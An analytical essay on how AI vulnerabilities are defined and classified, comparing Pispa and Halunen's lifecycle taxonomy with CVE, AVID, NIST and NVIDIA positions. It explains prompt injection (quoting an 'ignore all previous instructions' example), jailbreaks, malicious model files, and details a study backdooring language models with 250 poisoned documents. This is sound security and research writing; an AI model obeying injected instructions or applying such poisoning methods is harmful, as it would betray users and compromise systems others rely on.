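# Classifying AI vulnerabilities by lifecycle stage and affected attribute, and why public databases do not record them that way

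## Machine-learning attacks, vulnerability records and the proposed classification

An AI vulnerability is a flaw in an artificial-intelligence system that someone can exploit. Some are ordinary programming mistakes. Others lie in the data used to train the system, or in what the system learned from that data, and have no close counterpart in conventional software. *A Comprehensive Artificial Intelligence Vulnerability Taxonomy* (2024), by Pispa and Halunen of the National Defense University in Helsinki, proposes giving every AI vulnerability three labels: the stage of the system's life it belongs to, the properties it damages (accuracy, fairness, safety and so on), and how far it lets an attacker push the system away from its intended behaviour. Pispa and Halunen say that public vulnerability databases do not hold enough information to fill in those labels for real products.

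### How a model is trained and used

A machine-learning model is a mathematical function with many adjustable values, called parameters, which a training program sets. In supervised learning, the standard textbook case, engineers collect examples labeled with the right answers, such as photographs of road signs with the name of each sign. The program feeds a photograph x into the model f, compares the output with the correct label y, and computes the loss, a number that grows with the error. It then adjusts the parameters θ slightly to reduce the loss, and repeats this over the whole collection many times. The goal is to find the θ that minimizes the average of loss(f_θ(x), y) over all the training examples. The engineers then test the model and deploy it. After deployment, the parameters usually stay fixed, and the model returns a label for each new photograph.

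Developers train large language models, the systems behind chatbots, on vast amounts of unlabelled text. The model predicts a hidden part of a passage, and the training program checks the prediction against the original text. Developers then train the model further for particular tasks. In use, the model receives one continuous run of text that starts with standing instructions from the application's designer (the system prompt). The application adds the user's words below them, sometimes with documents it has fetched from elsewhere.

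In conventional software, behaviour comes from code that a programmer wrote, so a reviewer can usually trace a flaw to a specific file, line and version. A machine-learning system can behave badly even when its code is faultless, because much of its behaviour depends on the parameters θ, which are learned from data. For example, two sign classifiers may run the same program, but one was trained on photographs that an intruder had relabelled. A reviewer who compares the two programs line by line will find no difference. The owner may have to clean the data and retrain the model, because there is no faulty line to patch.

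*Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) terminology for this field, attributes the new routes of attack to the statistical, data-based nature of machine learning. Attackers can also use conventional methods to break into the servers and software libraries that an AI system runs on. Engineers adopt most defences against the new attacks because they appear to work, and no one has security proofs for common machine-learning algorithms like those cryptographers have for some of theirs.

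### Five kinds of attack

Vassilev and colleagues counted more than 11,354 papers on such attacks posted to one preprint server between 2021 and July 2024. Five kinds of attack come up repeatedly.

Poisoning is tampering with the data or models used to build a system, so that the system learns the wrong thing. A spammer might slip his own messages into a mail filter's training data, marked as legitimate, and the filter would learn to let them through. Researchers described poisoning attacks in 2006 on software that generates signatures for computer worms, and in 2008 on spam classifiers. An attacker can also tamper with a model's parameters directly, for instance in a ready-made model that companies download and reuse.

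A backdoor is hidden behaviour in a model that appears only when a chosen trigger is present. An image classifier might work normally until a small square of white pixels appears in the picture, and then return whatever label the attacker picked. The attacker usually has to alter both the training data, to plant the behaviour, and an input, to add the trigger. Vassilev and colleagues know of no other attack that needs control of both.

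An adversarial example is an input altered so that a trained model produces the wrong output. Often the change is too slight for a person to notice. For example, an attacker might mark a stop sign so that a car's vision system classifies it as a speed-limit sign. The attacker exploits an error in the function the model learned, without tampering with its training or parameters.

Model inversion means recovering information about the training data by querying the model. Someone with access to a diagnostic model might work out, from its answers alone, details of a patient whose record was in the training data. The terminology is not settled. The nearest term in the NIST document is "data reconstruction", while Pispa and Halunen list both "model inversion" and "training data inversion" without defining either.

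Prompt injection is text placed in a language model's input that makes the model follow an attacker's instructions. In a harmless example from *CWE-1427*, an entry in MITRE's catalogue of flaw types, an application asks a chatbot to explain the difference between two catalogue numbers that the user types in. After the second number, the user adds an order to ignore all previous instructions and write a pirate poem about a parrot. The application sends it all as one prompt, and the chatbot writes the poem. If a program executed the model's output as code, the same trick could run the attacker's commands on the machine. The injected text can also come from a web page or document that the application fetches.

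Security engineers usually classify damage as a loss of confidentiality (secrecy), integrity (freedom from tampering) or availability (access when needed). The five attacks fit these categories reasonably well. Model inversion breaks confidentiality, adversarial examples break integrity, and poisoning can break integrity, or availability if it ruins the model for everyone. Prompt injection can break all three. But fairness and physical safety have no category of their own. A car misreading a stop sign would count as a loss of integrity, a term that probably doesn't convey the danger to the driver.

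### Weakness, vulnerability, attack and incident

People use these four words loosely, and a good deal of confusion about the databases follows, because different databases count different things.

A weakness is a general type of flaw. MITRE's *About CWE* defines it as a condition in a software, firmware, hardware or service component that could, in some circumstances, contribute to a vulnerability. A vulnerability is one occurrence of a weakness in one product. The CVE Program's *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* (2026) define it as "an instance of one or more weaknesses in a Product that can be exploited", resulting in harm to confidentiality, integrity or availability. People disagree about whether that wording suits AI systems. An attack is a deliberate attempt to exploit a vulnerability, and it may fail. An incident is an event in which an AI system caused, or nearly caused,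 harm. It needs no attacker, so a self-driving car malfunctioning and hitting a barrier is an incident. *Practice-Informed, Practice-Ready* (Bieringer, McGregor and colleagues, 2026), a proposal for reporting incidents, defines a narrower "AI security incident", in which the system's confidentiality, integrity or availability suffers and harm to people, infrastructure, legal rights, property or the environment follows.

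The pirate poem illustrates the weakness that MITRE numbers CWE-1427, in which an application builds its prompts in a way that leaves the language model unable to tell the developer's instructions from the user's input. In mid-October 2026, GCVE's *Improper Neutralization of Input Used for LLM Prompting*, a page on a public site that republishes vulnerability records, listed 19 vulnerabilities under this weakness. They affect unrelated products, including the software-development platform GitLab, a set of Amazon tools for building AI agents, and Context7, which supplies documentation to AI coding assistants. The count follows a CVE Program rule that products made vulnerable by the same shared code get one identifier, while products with separate code should get separate ones, even if they contain the same kind of mistake.

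A label that fits an incident need not fit the vulnerability behind it. Under certain conditions, the GitLab flaw could have let a logged-in user insert text into an AI agent's instructions, and the agent might then have run commands that appeared to come from other users. A GitLab employee found the flaw, and CISA, the US government's cybersecurity agency, recorded no exploitation. If intruders had used it against three companies that had not yet installed the corrected version, there would have been three incidents but only one vulnerability. The flaw could have exposed one company's secrets and introduced errors into another's code. Conversely, as Bieringer and colleagues point out, an intruder may need several vulnerabilities to cause a single incident.

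### The public record systems

Several systems keep track of these things, and their abbreviations are hard to avoid.

- CVE (Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures) is an international programme that gives each publicly known flaw in a product a unique identifier and a short record, which the product's own maker often writes.
- CWE (Common Weakness Enumeration) is the catalogue of weakness types to which CVE records can point.
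- CVSS (Common Vulnerability Scoring System) is the standard method for scoring severity; the GitLab flaw scored 7.3 out of 10, which counts as high.
- ATLAS is a catalogue of techniques for attacking AI systems, with case studies, from MITRE, the American organisation that also publishes CWE.
- AIID (the AI Incident Database) is a public collection of reported harms and near-harms involving AI.
- AVID (the AI Vulnerability Database) is an open collection of AI failures run by the AI Risk and Vulnerability Alliance, a non-profit.

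The US National Vulnerability Database (NVD), operated by NIST, adds scores and classifications to CVE records. NIST's *Vulnerabilities* describes the main purpose of CVE as identifying vulnerabilities and tying them to specific versions of code. That works well for GitLab, whose record lists exactly which releases are affected. It is less clear what version number would identify a poisoned collection of photographs.

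The AI collections are small compared with the research literature. For July 2026, Bieringer and colleagues counted a little over 1,500 entries each in AIID and AVID, and 31 case studies in ATLAS. They also found that most such databases rely on third-party media articles. So few entries come from the people who built or ran the system, who are the most likely to know how it went wrong.

### The proposal of 2024

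Pispa and Halunen presented their paper at the European Conference on Cyber Warfare and Security. They observed that AI has no widely accepted equivalent of CVE, CWE and CVSS, which conventional software has. They accepted that these systems can be useful for AI too, but thought that flaws in AI systems call for finer distinctions. They searched academic indexes, as well as Google to find guidance from companies and public agencies, and reviewed six works.

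Of the six, only AVID is meant to classify AI vulnerabilities. The researchers' main objection was that, as they read it, AVID covers only model development and so has no place for problems that start after deployment, such as a sensor whose signal slowly degrades. They also found its categories uneven. They thought "environmental safety" was too broad and "excessive queries" too narrow, and they could not see what the vulnerability was in a model's lack of a global explanation.

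ATLAS posed a different problem because it lists attacks. One vulnerability can allow several attacks, so classifying vulnerabilities with ATLAS would mean entering the same flaw in several places. Pispa and Halunen also thought it too detailed, and some of its techniques concern the product around the model more than the model itself. *Attacking Artificial Intelligence*, a 2019 report by Marcus Comiter, sorts altered inputs by whether a human can perceive the change and whether it is physical or digital. Pispa and Halunen rejected both divisions for vulnerabilities because visibility depends on how stealthy the attacker was, and the physical or digital character depends on where the owner uses the system. They wanted to keep Comiter's attention to the attacker's intent, and their third label reflects it.

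The other three works are general guidance. Google's Secure AI Framework offered a few broad recommendations but no classification. The *AI Security and Privacy Guide* from OWASP, a software security foundation, lists attacks. Pispa and Halunen took from it mainly the minimum requirement that any complete scheme have room for the vulnerabilities those attacks exploit. They borrowed most from ENISA, the European Union's cybersecurity agency. Its framework follows an AI system from the business reason for building it to maintenance and retraining, and supplied most of their list of properties that a trustworthy system should have.

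The proposed classification describes a vulnerability in three ways. The first is the phase of the system's life it affects: development, training, or deployment, which includes everyday operation. The second is which attributes of a trustworthy system exploiting it damages: accuracy, fairness, privacy, reliability, resiliency, robustness or safety. The third is a seven-step scale for how far the system can depart from its creator's intention and how much the attacker can steer it. The phase is included because someone who reads about a new vulnerability should be able to tell which part of their own pipeline to check.

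Pispa and Halunen then tried the scheme on two cases from research articles: a programmable chip with hidden malicious circuitry that runs an image-recognition network, and the altered traffic signs. They acknowledged that these are ways of attacking systems, not vulnerabilities in specific ones. They classified no specific vulnerabilities, although the scheme is meant for sharing information about them. To do so, they wrote, they would have needed information that is not public or had to rely on public databases that "do not contain all the relevant information for classification".

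Pispa and Halunen treat this as a shortcoming of the databases, and it may be one, perhaps because the records simply lack the right fields. But a new field would stay empty if a product's maker never disclosed how the model was trained. The classification may also require information that no record of a flaw could provide. The chip example gives some reason to think so. Even with a full research article, Pispa and Halunen could only narrow the effect to one of two levels, because the answer depended on how the owner had built the network into a larger system.

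## When a flaw in an AI system counts as a vulnerability

Someone has to decide that a flaw is a vulnerability before anyone can give it the three labels. In the CVE system, the numbering authorities decide. These are the organisations that assign identifiers and publish the records, and often the authority is the maker of the affected product. AVID uses a much looser test, and some researchers want a different word for most of what goes wrong in models.

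### The CVE definition

The CVE Program's current rules, in force since 25 August 2026, define a vulnerability as an exploitable weakness in a product that harms confidentiality, integrity or availability. After a semicolon, the definition continues with "a set of conditions or behaviors" by which someone can violate "an explicit or implicit security policy". It is unclear whether the second part restates the first or adds to it, and this matters for AI. A developer's rule that a chatbot must not explain how to make a nerve agent is clearly a policy, but people can reasonably disagree about whether it is a security policy.

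The Erlang Ecosystem Foundation's *CVE Criteria*, the guidance of one numbering authority, still contains an older version of the definition, in which a vulnerability is a weakness in "the computational logic found in software and hardware components". Learned parameters do not fit easily under "computational logic". They fit better under the newer wording, "conditions or behaviors", which leaves more room for flaws in models.

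On either version, a flaw needs a security impact to count as a vulnerability, such as giving an attacker more access or making the target less available. Suppose a hospital's model misdiagnoses older patients more often than younger ones because its training data included few older patients. Patients may come to serious harm, but nobody has exploited anything, so there is no vulnerability to give a CVE identifier. If an intruder had poisoned the training data to produce the same errors, the harm to patients would be the same, but it would result from a loss of integrity, and the flaw that let the intruder in could get an identifier.

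The rules leave numbering authorities a lot of discretion, with two limits that bear on AI. An authority must not base a decision solely on the type of technology, and the CVE Program lists artificial intelligence and machine learning as examples of such types. If an authority still can't decide after a good-faith effort, it should assign an identifier anyway, so that people can discuss the "Vulnerability-like" issue under a common name.

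### AVID's failure modes and the wider notion of a flaw

AVID defines a vulnerability as "a high-level evidence of an AI failure mode" (quoted in Tuovinen and Halunen, *What Is an AI Vulnerability, and Why Should We Care?*). It pairs each vulnerability with reports, and defines a report as "one example of a particular vulnerability occurring, supported by qualitative or quantitative evaluation". Neither definition mentions an attacker or a security property.

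Tuovinen and Halunen think this is too broad. One AVID entry covers ChatGPT's failure to follow users' instructions about which words to use. Another covers a faked video of Ukraine's president, in which the AI presumably did what its user wanted. AVID has since stopped adding vulnerability entries.

They also concede that a failure that looks harmless in one setting may be exploitable in another. A chatbot that ignores instructions about which words to use is a nuisance to someone writing a poem. If a company relies on the same chatbot to leave customers' names out of its replies, the failure could expose private data. So they doubt that looking for AI vulnerabilities is very useful without considering how people use the system.

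In *Coordinated Flaw Disclosure for AI*, Cattell, Ghosh and Kaffee (2024) keep the CVE definition and add a broader term, "flaw", for "any unexpected model behavior" that falls outside "the defined intent and scope of the model design". They want developers to state that intent and scope in an extended model card, a document that accompanies a model and describes its purpose. An independent panel would settle disputes.

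Cattell and colleagues give two reasons why machine learning needs its own term. The first is statistical validity. Everybody expects a spam filter to make mistakes, so its maker learns very little from a report that it let one bad email through, and even thousands of missed emails may require only new training data. A report of a simple procedure that gets almost any email past the filter is much more useful. Between those two cases, it can be hard to say when a collection of errors becomes a problem, and they would decide case by case. This is easier to judge in conventional software, where an attacker either can or can't run commands on the server.

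Their other reason is that many serious complaints about models concern bias or trustworthiness, which usually fall outside security. Suppose an auditor certifies that a model treats demographic groups equally, and someone later finds it biased against a group the auditor never examined. The people affected need to know and the developer needs a chance to fix it, even though no attacker is involved. Such reports are hard to judge because the person complaining may have seen an unrepresentative sample of the model's decisions.

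A problem with this definition is that developers write the documents that others will judge them by. Cattell and colleagues include known limitations in their definition of scope, so a developer who wrote "may perform poorly for older patients" on the model card could argue that poor performance for them is not a flaw. Cattell and colleagues do propose extending the scope to cover common uses that the developer didn't foresee. That would stop some evasions, but it might not stop this one.

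### NVIDIA's argument against CVEs for models

NVIDIA's technical blog post *Why CVEs Belong in Frameworks and Apps, Not AI Models* argues that CVE identifiers should go to frameworks, the software libraries that load and run models, and to the applications built on them. For any CVE proposed for a model, NVIDIA would ask whether the model has failed at its intended function in a way that violates a security property, and whether the problem is specific enough to that model that an identifier would help users find and fix it. NVIDIA thinks the answer to both questions is almost always no.

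A trained model is a file of numbers that does nothing until a framework loads it, so NVIDIA looks for exploitable mistakes in the surrounding code, such as careless handling of user sessions. But the CVE definition covers weaknesses in a product and does not require them to be in code. NVIDIA's paraphrase of the definition also leaves out the part about behaviours and policies. Two systems can also run the same program with different model files, as the two sign classifiers do, so a warning to users has to identify the file.

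NVIDIA next argues that a model under attack is working as designed, and compares it to a database. In an SQL injection attack, a visitor types a database command into a web form, and the website passes it to the database without checking it. The database executes the command correctly, so the fault is the website's. NVIDIA applies the same reasoning to adversarial examples, leaks of training data, and jailbreaks (prompts that get a model to produce what its developers meant it to refuse). In each case the model applies its parameters as trained, and the application has failed to detect or limit hostile queries.

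This argument confuses two meanings of "as designed". A model always computes its output from its parameters, and by that standard it could never fail, but it doesn't always do what its developers wanted. Developers put a good deal of work into making chatbots refuse some requests, whereas nobody builds a database to refuse well-formed commands on moral grounds. Under the CVE rules, a product can work as designed and still have a vulnerability. Numbering authorities should count insecure default settings as vulnerabilities, even though somebody chose them. They may also count sending data unencrypted, because attitudes to it have changed, and the CVE Program cites a 2020 identifier as an example.

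Another problem with the database comparison is that a website can use a database safely by cleaning up what visitors type, but it is doubtful that a secure way of using a language model exists, since most defences rest on trial and error. Under the CVE Program's rules, when products are vulnerable because they use another product's functionality, each gets its own identifier if a secure way of using that functionality exists, and otherwise one identifier covers them all. The lack of a secure way would therefore count against blaming each application separately. However, an authority that is uncertain should give each vulnerable product its own identifier, so in practice the rule may lead to the result NVIDIA wants.

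NVIDIA also points out that every model outsiders can query freely is exposed to extraction, data leakage and adversarial examples. An identifier for one model's weakness would then add no information. But SQL injection also affects many products, and each can still get its own CVE identifier. The decision should depend on whether the finding is specific enough for the users of one model to act on, as a reliable method for getting past one company's spam filter surely is.

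Past cases don't settle the matter. In 2019 the firm Skylight Cyber found a vulnerability in Cylance's malware detector. Cattell and colleagues recount that CERT, a body that coordinates vulnerability reports, published a note on it, but it never received a CVE. A problem in the security company Proofpoint's system did receive one, CVE-2019-20634, which they describe as the first for an issue caused by a machine-learning model. An attacker who collected enough of the system's classification scores could train a copy of its model and look for ways to exploit it. The fix, revealing less information to outsiders, was in the application, as NVIDIA would expect, but the flaw still got a CVE.

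One CVE rule does favour NVIDIA. Under this rule, numbering authorities should not count the ability to bypass an inherently imperfect detection technique as a vulnerability, unless the technique is fundamentally ineffective or its implementation has a specific vulnerability. Malware detection is one such imperfect technique, and training a chatbot to refuse is arguably another. Most jailbreaks would therefore probably not qualify, whether the fault lies in the model or the application.

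NVIDIA argues that CVEs exist to track "discrete, fixable weaknesses" and that most attacks on models exploit something nobody can patch in the model. Under the CVE rules, though, authorities should assign identifiers whether or not a fix is available, even for products whose makers no longer issue fixes. A hospital that learns its model leaks patient records can take it offline or restrict who may query it long before anyone retrains it. NVIDIA's objection is stronger for models that companies run on their own servers. Users usually can't see which version they are using, as Cattell and colleagues note, and nobody can reproduce a problem once the company has fixed it.

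### Malicious files and poisoned data

Many attacks described as attacks on models actually exploit the software that loads them. For instance, loading a file in pickle, a common format for saving Python objects, can execute commands hidden in the file. An attacker can also put code in a layer of the model, where it runs whenever the model computes an answer. NVIDIA says the flaw in such cases is not in the model, because converting the file to a safe format or switching frameworks removes the risk, so any CVE belongs to the framework.

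That is convincing when a loader runs code that it should have ignored, but less so when the loader's developers warn in its documentation that it runs code. Numbering authorities may decide that a well-documented and widely known default is not a vulnerability, which leaves only the file to warn people about. Under the CVE Program's rules, a file that the attacker wrote from scratch as general-purpose malicious code must not count as a vulnerability, but a legitimate product that the attacker tampered with may count.

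NVIDIA makes one exception to its general position, for deliberately poisoned training data. It describes the resulting backdoored file as a "discrete, trackable artifact" that may deserve a CVE, but thinks checking where data and models come from is often the better approach.

Those checks help a company decide whether to download a model, but they are less useful to a company that deployed it last year and now needs to know whether it has the bad version. The CVE Program also lists backdoors and supply-chain compromises among the modifications that an authority may count as vulnerabilities, so calling poisoning a supply-chain issue doesn't justify excluding it. The exception also weakens NVIDIA's starting point, because the flaw in a backdoored model is in the numbers themselves. NVIDIA's exception covers only deliberate poisoning, although a model that picked up an equally reliable trigger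 by accident would be just as easy to track.

NVIDIA's argument is mostly sound as advice about where to put defences, but it is a weaker guide to what the CVE definition covers. Microsoft's severity classification for AI systems considers what the attacker gains rather than where the flaw is located. It lists prompt injection, adversarial examples and poisoning as types of vulnerability. Microsoft rates a prompt injection as critical if it exposes another user's data without any action by that user. If the attacker can only influence the text the model generates, Microsoft treats it as a content-related issue and assesses it separately. It rates poisoning as critical when the model makes decisions about other people, and low when it affects only the attacker.

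### The CVE AI Working Group's playbook

The CVE Program has been trying to produce its own guidance. In January 2025 its AI Working Group surveyed members about which cases should receive identifiers, and the CVE Program (2025) called the results "surprisingly mixed". The group also set out to clarify its terms by distinguishing models from systems, architectures and parameters. According to the security company Zafran's *No CVE No Problem*, one early conclusion was that a prompt injection should generally not receive a CVE if it only gets around a detector, but could if it exposes personal data or reveals hidden functionality.

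By the autumn the group had a draft playbook for organisations that release products containing AI. The CVE Program's *CVE Board Meeting Minutes* (2025) for 1 October describe it as focusing on prompt injection and on deserialization bugs, in which loading a model file runs an attacker's code. The group told the Board that the models themselves cause fewer of the problems than the products built on them, which is close to NVIDIA's view. Board members discussed whether to publish the playbook as a white paper or a blog post, and asked for precise guidance on distinguishing vulnerabilities from weaknesses and exploits. Adding case studies to the CVE website had broad support.

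As of early October 2026, the programme does not appear to have published the playbook. The CVE Program's *CVE Board Meeting Minutes* (2026) for 21 January do not mention it, and the rules approved that August have no separate section on AI. A large online forum that the CVE Program (2026) held in July dealt instead with the flood of reports from people using AI to find software vulnerabilities. For now, numbering authorities have to apply the general rules to AI themselves.

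### Four criteria for harmful exploitation

Tuovinen and Halunen wanted to know how much real harm AI vulnerabilities had caused. They counted only the database entries that met all four of their criteria.

- Incident: the entry rests on a reliable report of a real event, so hypothetical scenarios and unconfirmed allegations don't count.
- Intrusion: someone deliberately exploited a weakness in the system.
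- Impact: the event caused demonstrable harm in the real world.
- Intelligence: the vulnerability was in an AI component, and was not a traditional vulnerability in a system that happens to include AI.

These criteria identify cases where someone exploited an AI vulnerability and caused harm, so they are too strict to define a vulnerability. The GitLab flaw is a vulnerability with a CVE identifier, but it fails the incident, intrusion and impact criteria because it has no recorded exploitation. Tuovinen and Halunen found only six entries that fully met the criteria, but that count reflects recorded attacks and is weak evidence of how many exploitable flaws exist.

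The intelligence criterion also depends on the dispute over whether faults lie in models or in applications. If NVIDIA is right that the fault nearly always lies in the surrounding software, hardly any case could meet the criterion.

### Three cases

The table shows how each approach would probably treat three cases. In the first, a user gets a public chatbot to write instructions that its developers trained it to refuse, without seeing anyone else's data or running any commands. In the second, a hiring model ranks women below equally qualified men because of its training data, although its documentation promises equal treatment. In the third, an intruder replaces a popular model file with a copy containing hidden code that steals passwords from people who load the file.

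| | Jailbroken chatbot | Biased model nobody attacked | Code hidden in a model file |
|---|---|---|---|
| CVE Program rules | Probably not a vulnerability, because the user bypassed an imperfect safeguard | Not a vulnerability, because there is no security impact | Possibly a vulnerability in the altered file, and in the loader if it should not have run the code |
| NVIDIA | Not a flaw in the model; at most one in the application | Not a vulnerability, but a statistical property of the model | A vulnerability in the framework |
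| AVID's definition | A vulnerability | A vulnerability | Arguable, since the model may work normally |
| Flaw, as defined by Cattell and colleagues | A flaw, if the content is outside the documented scope | A flaw, given enough statistical evidence | Probably a conventional security report |
| Four criteria of Tuovinen and Halunen | Met only if demonstrable harm followed | Not met, because there was no intruder | Probably not met, because the flaw is in ordinary software |

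The biased hiring model is the hardest case for the three-part classification. Pispa and Halunen include fairness among the attributes that a vulnerability can damage. Even if CVE records had a field for fairness, a numbering authority would reject a report about the hiring model, so the field would be used only where an attacker could cause the bias, for instance by poisoning the training data. AVID's definition would include the hiring model, but would also mix it with failures that nobody could exploit.

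## What a lifecycle stage label says

The lifecycle stage, the first of Pispa and Halunen's three labels, can be hard to assign, although it looks like the easiest. A vulnerability can belong to development, training or deployment in several senses, and for some common attacks the phase depends on which sense is used.

### The three phases

During development, engineers design the system and assemble its parts. Vulnerabilities in this phase affect what they use to build it, but not the learning process. Pispa and Halunen's examples are poisoned software libraries, poisoned models trained by others, and other flaws in the development pipeline that could compromise the finished product.

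Training is the phase in which the system learns to turn inputs into the outputs its makers want. An attacker can poison the training data at this stage, or the data can be unrepresentative, either by accident or because somebody deliberately left things out. Pispa and Halunen also place poisoned federated learning in this stage. In federated learning, many participants train one model by sending updates to a central server, so a hostile participant can damage the model everyone shares.

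Deployment covers the system's release, everyday use, and any later maintenance or modification. The examples include model inversion, adversarial examples and "training drift due to continuous learning". The last presumably means that a system that keeps learning after release gradually moves away from what its makers intended.

Pispa and Halunen want the label to direct readers of a disclosure to the right part of their own pipeline, but they describe it in different ways. They call it the phase that the vulnerability "affects", its "location" in the lifecycle, and the "attack vector", which they explain as where in the lifecycle the vulnerability "presents itself". In their two worked examples, the label marks when the attacker acts. They place the malicious chip under development because the attacker slips it into the supply chain, and the altered traffic signs under deployment because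 cars encounter them on the road. But when engineers accidentally collect unrepresentative photographs, a flaw that involves no attacker, Pispa and Halunen place it under training, which is when it arose. By that standard, the traffic signs would also belong under training, because that is when the classifier learned the function that the altered signs exploit.

### How other bodies divide the lifecycle

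ENISA's *AI Cybersecurity Challenges* (2020), which is older than the ENISA framework that Pispa and Halunen cite, divides the AI lifecycle into twelve phases. The first is defining a business goal, and the last is "business understanding", when a company assesses the model's impact. ENISA acknowledges that some boundaries between phases are a matter of presentation. Tuning a model is usually part of training, and so, arguably, is transfer learning, in which a company trains a ready-made model further. Some projects also skip phases.

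Vassilev and colleagues (NIST, 2025) list only two "stages of learning", training and deployment. For generative AI, they divide training into pre-training on a very large collection of data and fine-tuning, which adapts the resulting model to particular uses.

*Cyber security risks to artificial intelligence* (2024) sorts 32 vulnerabilities into four phases: design, development, deployment and maintenance. The UK Department for Science, Innovation and Technology commissioned the work from the accountancy firm Grant Thornton UK and Manchester Metropolitan University, who reviewed the literature and interviewed experts and companies.

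| Activity | Pispa and Halunen | ENISA | NIST | Department for Science, Innovation and Technology |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deciding what to build and how | Development | Business goal definition; model selection | No separate stage | Design |
| Collecting and preparing data | Training | Data ingestion, exploration and pre-processing; feature selection | Training | Design, with some preparation in development |
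| Training the model | Training | Model training; model tuning | Training | Development |
| Adapting a ready-made model | Development or training | Transfer learning | Training (fine-tuning) | Development |
| Putting the system into use | Deployment | Model deployment | Deployment | Deployment |
| Maintaining and retraining it | Deployment | Model maintenance | No separate stage | Maintenance |

Some disagreements between the schemes are only about where one stage ends and the next begins. For instance, the department puts unreliable data labelling under design because its design phase includes gathering data. Pispa and Halunen would call the same problem a training vulnerability. Anyone with the table could translate one label into the other.

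Other differences are harder to translate from one scheme to another. NIST, like Pispa and Halunen, places adversarial examples in deployment, but the department places them in development. It gives no reason, but it may be that the department calls the vulnerability "susceptibility to input perturbation", and a model becomes susceptible while it learns. The department also puts prompt injection under development, as a failure to check inputs, but puts model stealing, in which an attacker copies a model, under deployment. The stage seems to depend on whether the name describes a property of the system or something an attacker does. AVID divides the lifecycle differently again, into six stages.

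### Earlier classifications by time

Security researchers had been classifying flaws by when they were introduced for years before these documents appeared. In *A Taxonomy of Computer Program Security Flaws*, Landwehr and colleagues (1994) asked separately how each flaw got into a program, when it got in, and where in the system it was. The possible times were development, maintenance and operation, and the possible locations were parts of the system, such as the operating system or an application. Pispa and Halunen combine the questions of when and where when they write of a vulnerability's location in the lifecycle. MITRE's CWE catalogue still lists the phases in which people typically introduce a weakness.

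Landwehr also co-wrote *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* with Avizienis and colleagues (2004). It separates faults that arise in development from faults that arise in operation, and counts mistakes made during maintenance as development faults, whereas Pispa and Halunen would put them under deployment. The paper also describes how a fault can produce an error, meaning a wrong state inside the system, and how the error can lead to a failure, in which users no longer get correct service. A fault may lie dormant until some input activates it, so it can arise years before it affects anyone.

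*Can Machine Learning Be Secure?* (Barreno et al., 2006) divides attacks on machine learning into "causative" ones, which influence training, and "exploratory" ones, which probe a finished model or look for inputs it gets wrong. Poisoning is causative and adversarial examples are exploratory. The division is based on what an attacker does, so it may not match when a flaw arose.

Pispa and Halunen cite none of the three papers. The label would record when a flaw entered the system if they had followed Landwehr and colleagues, or when the attacker intervenes if they had followed Barreno and colleagues. Either rule would have determined which stage to assign to the altered traffic signs.

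### Five questions behind one label

A reader who sees a stage label could reasonably take it as the answer to any of these questions:

- Introduction: when did the flaw enter the system?
- Attack: when does the attacker act?
- Effect: when does the system misbehave?
- Detection: when could somebody find the flaw?
- Repair: when could somebody remove it or make it harmless?

In the altered stop sign case, the flaw enters during training, while the attack and its effect both occur during deployment. The car's maker could detect the flaw before release by testing the trained classifier on altered signs. The maker could repair it by training the classifier further, or by redesigning the car so that it also checks a map before ignoring a junction. Pispa and Halunen label this case "deployment". An engineer who took that label as advice about where to look might study cars on the road and neglect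 to test the model.

The time of the effect is the least useful of the five to record, because most vulnerabilities would get the same label. NIST notes that an attack on a system's availability can start in training or in deployment, but that people typically feel the impact in deployment. The same is true of most attacks on models, since a model that nobody uses yet can't do much harm. There are exceptions, such as a model file with hidden code that attacks a developer's computer as soon as the developer loads it.

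### A poisoned model that a second company reuses

In July 2023, researchers at Mithril Security altered an open-source language model so that it gave false information, and uploaded it to Hugging Face, the largest public site for sharing models. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology cites the case, known as PoisonGPT, to show how weak the supply chain is. Suppose a company had downloaded such a model, trained it further on its own documents, and sold the result as an office assistant.

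Under Pispa and Halunen's definitions, a poisoned pre-trained model can be classified under two phases. They list the reuse of such a model under development. But they define the training phase as covering the training of the model "whether it is a pre-trained model" or one built for the system, so if the attacker poisoned the original training data, the vulnerability also belongs under training. Each label is correct for a different organisation, because the poisoning happened when the original model was trained, and the company that reused it took it in as a component during development. NIST points out that in generative AI, different organisations often collect the data, train the model and build the application. A public record has to serve all of these organisations, even though their lifecycles differ.

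The attacker acts before the download, and the assistant misleads people when they use it. The second company's own training may not help, because researchers have found backdoors that survive fine-tuning and additional safety training. The company's best chance of detecting the problem is to test the model before adopting it. A cryptographic checksum would confirm that the file is the one the publisher released, but this doesn't help if the publisher is the attacker. NIST thinks that finding such flaws requires new methods, such as examining a model's internal workings for signs of a backdoor. The company could repair the assistant by replacing the model. It could also treat the model as untrusted and limit what its outputs can do, which would reduce the damage without removing the flaw.

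### A backdoor in the training data

Because a backdoor needs both poisoned training data and a trigger in the input, it divides the attacker's work between two phases.

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, tested how much poisoned training data an attacker needs to create a backdoor. Their study was a collaboration between Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute. Earlier experiments had assumed that the attacker controls a fixed percentage of the training data, such as 0.1 percent. Since developers train larger models on more text, under that assumption the attacker would need an unrealistic amount of poisoned text to affect a large model.

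The researchers trained 72 language models from scratch, with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion or 13 billion parameters. They trained each size on about 20 tokens (words or pieces of words) per parameter, and the two smaller sizes also on half and double that amount. They scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random through the text, and ran each combination three times. Each poisoned document started with up to 1,000 characters of an ordinary text, followed by the trigger phrase and 400 to 900 randomly chosen tokens. These documents were meant to teach the model to write gibberish after the trigger and behave normally otherwise.

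The researchers tested the attack by giving the models 300 prompts with and without the trigger and measuring the perplexity of the outputs. Perplexity is the exponential of the average of −log p, where p is the probability a language model assigns to each token, so it is low for fluent text and very high for gibberish. They counted a rise of more than 50 with the trigger as a success.

The number of poisoned documents mattered much more than their percentage of the training data. The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents but worked with 250 at every model size, and perplexity had risen by more than 200 by the end of training. The largest models had read over 20 times as much clean text as the smallest ones, and the poisoned documents made up only 0.00016 percent of the largest models' training tokens.

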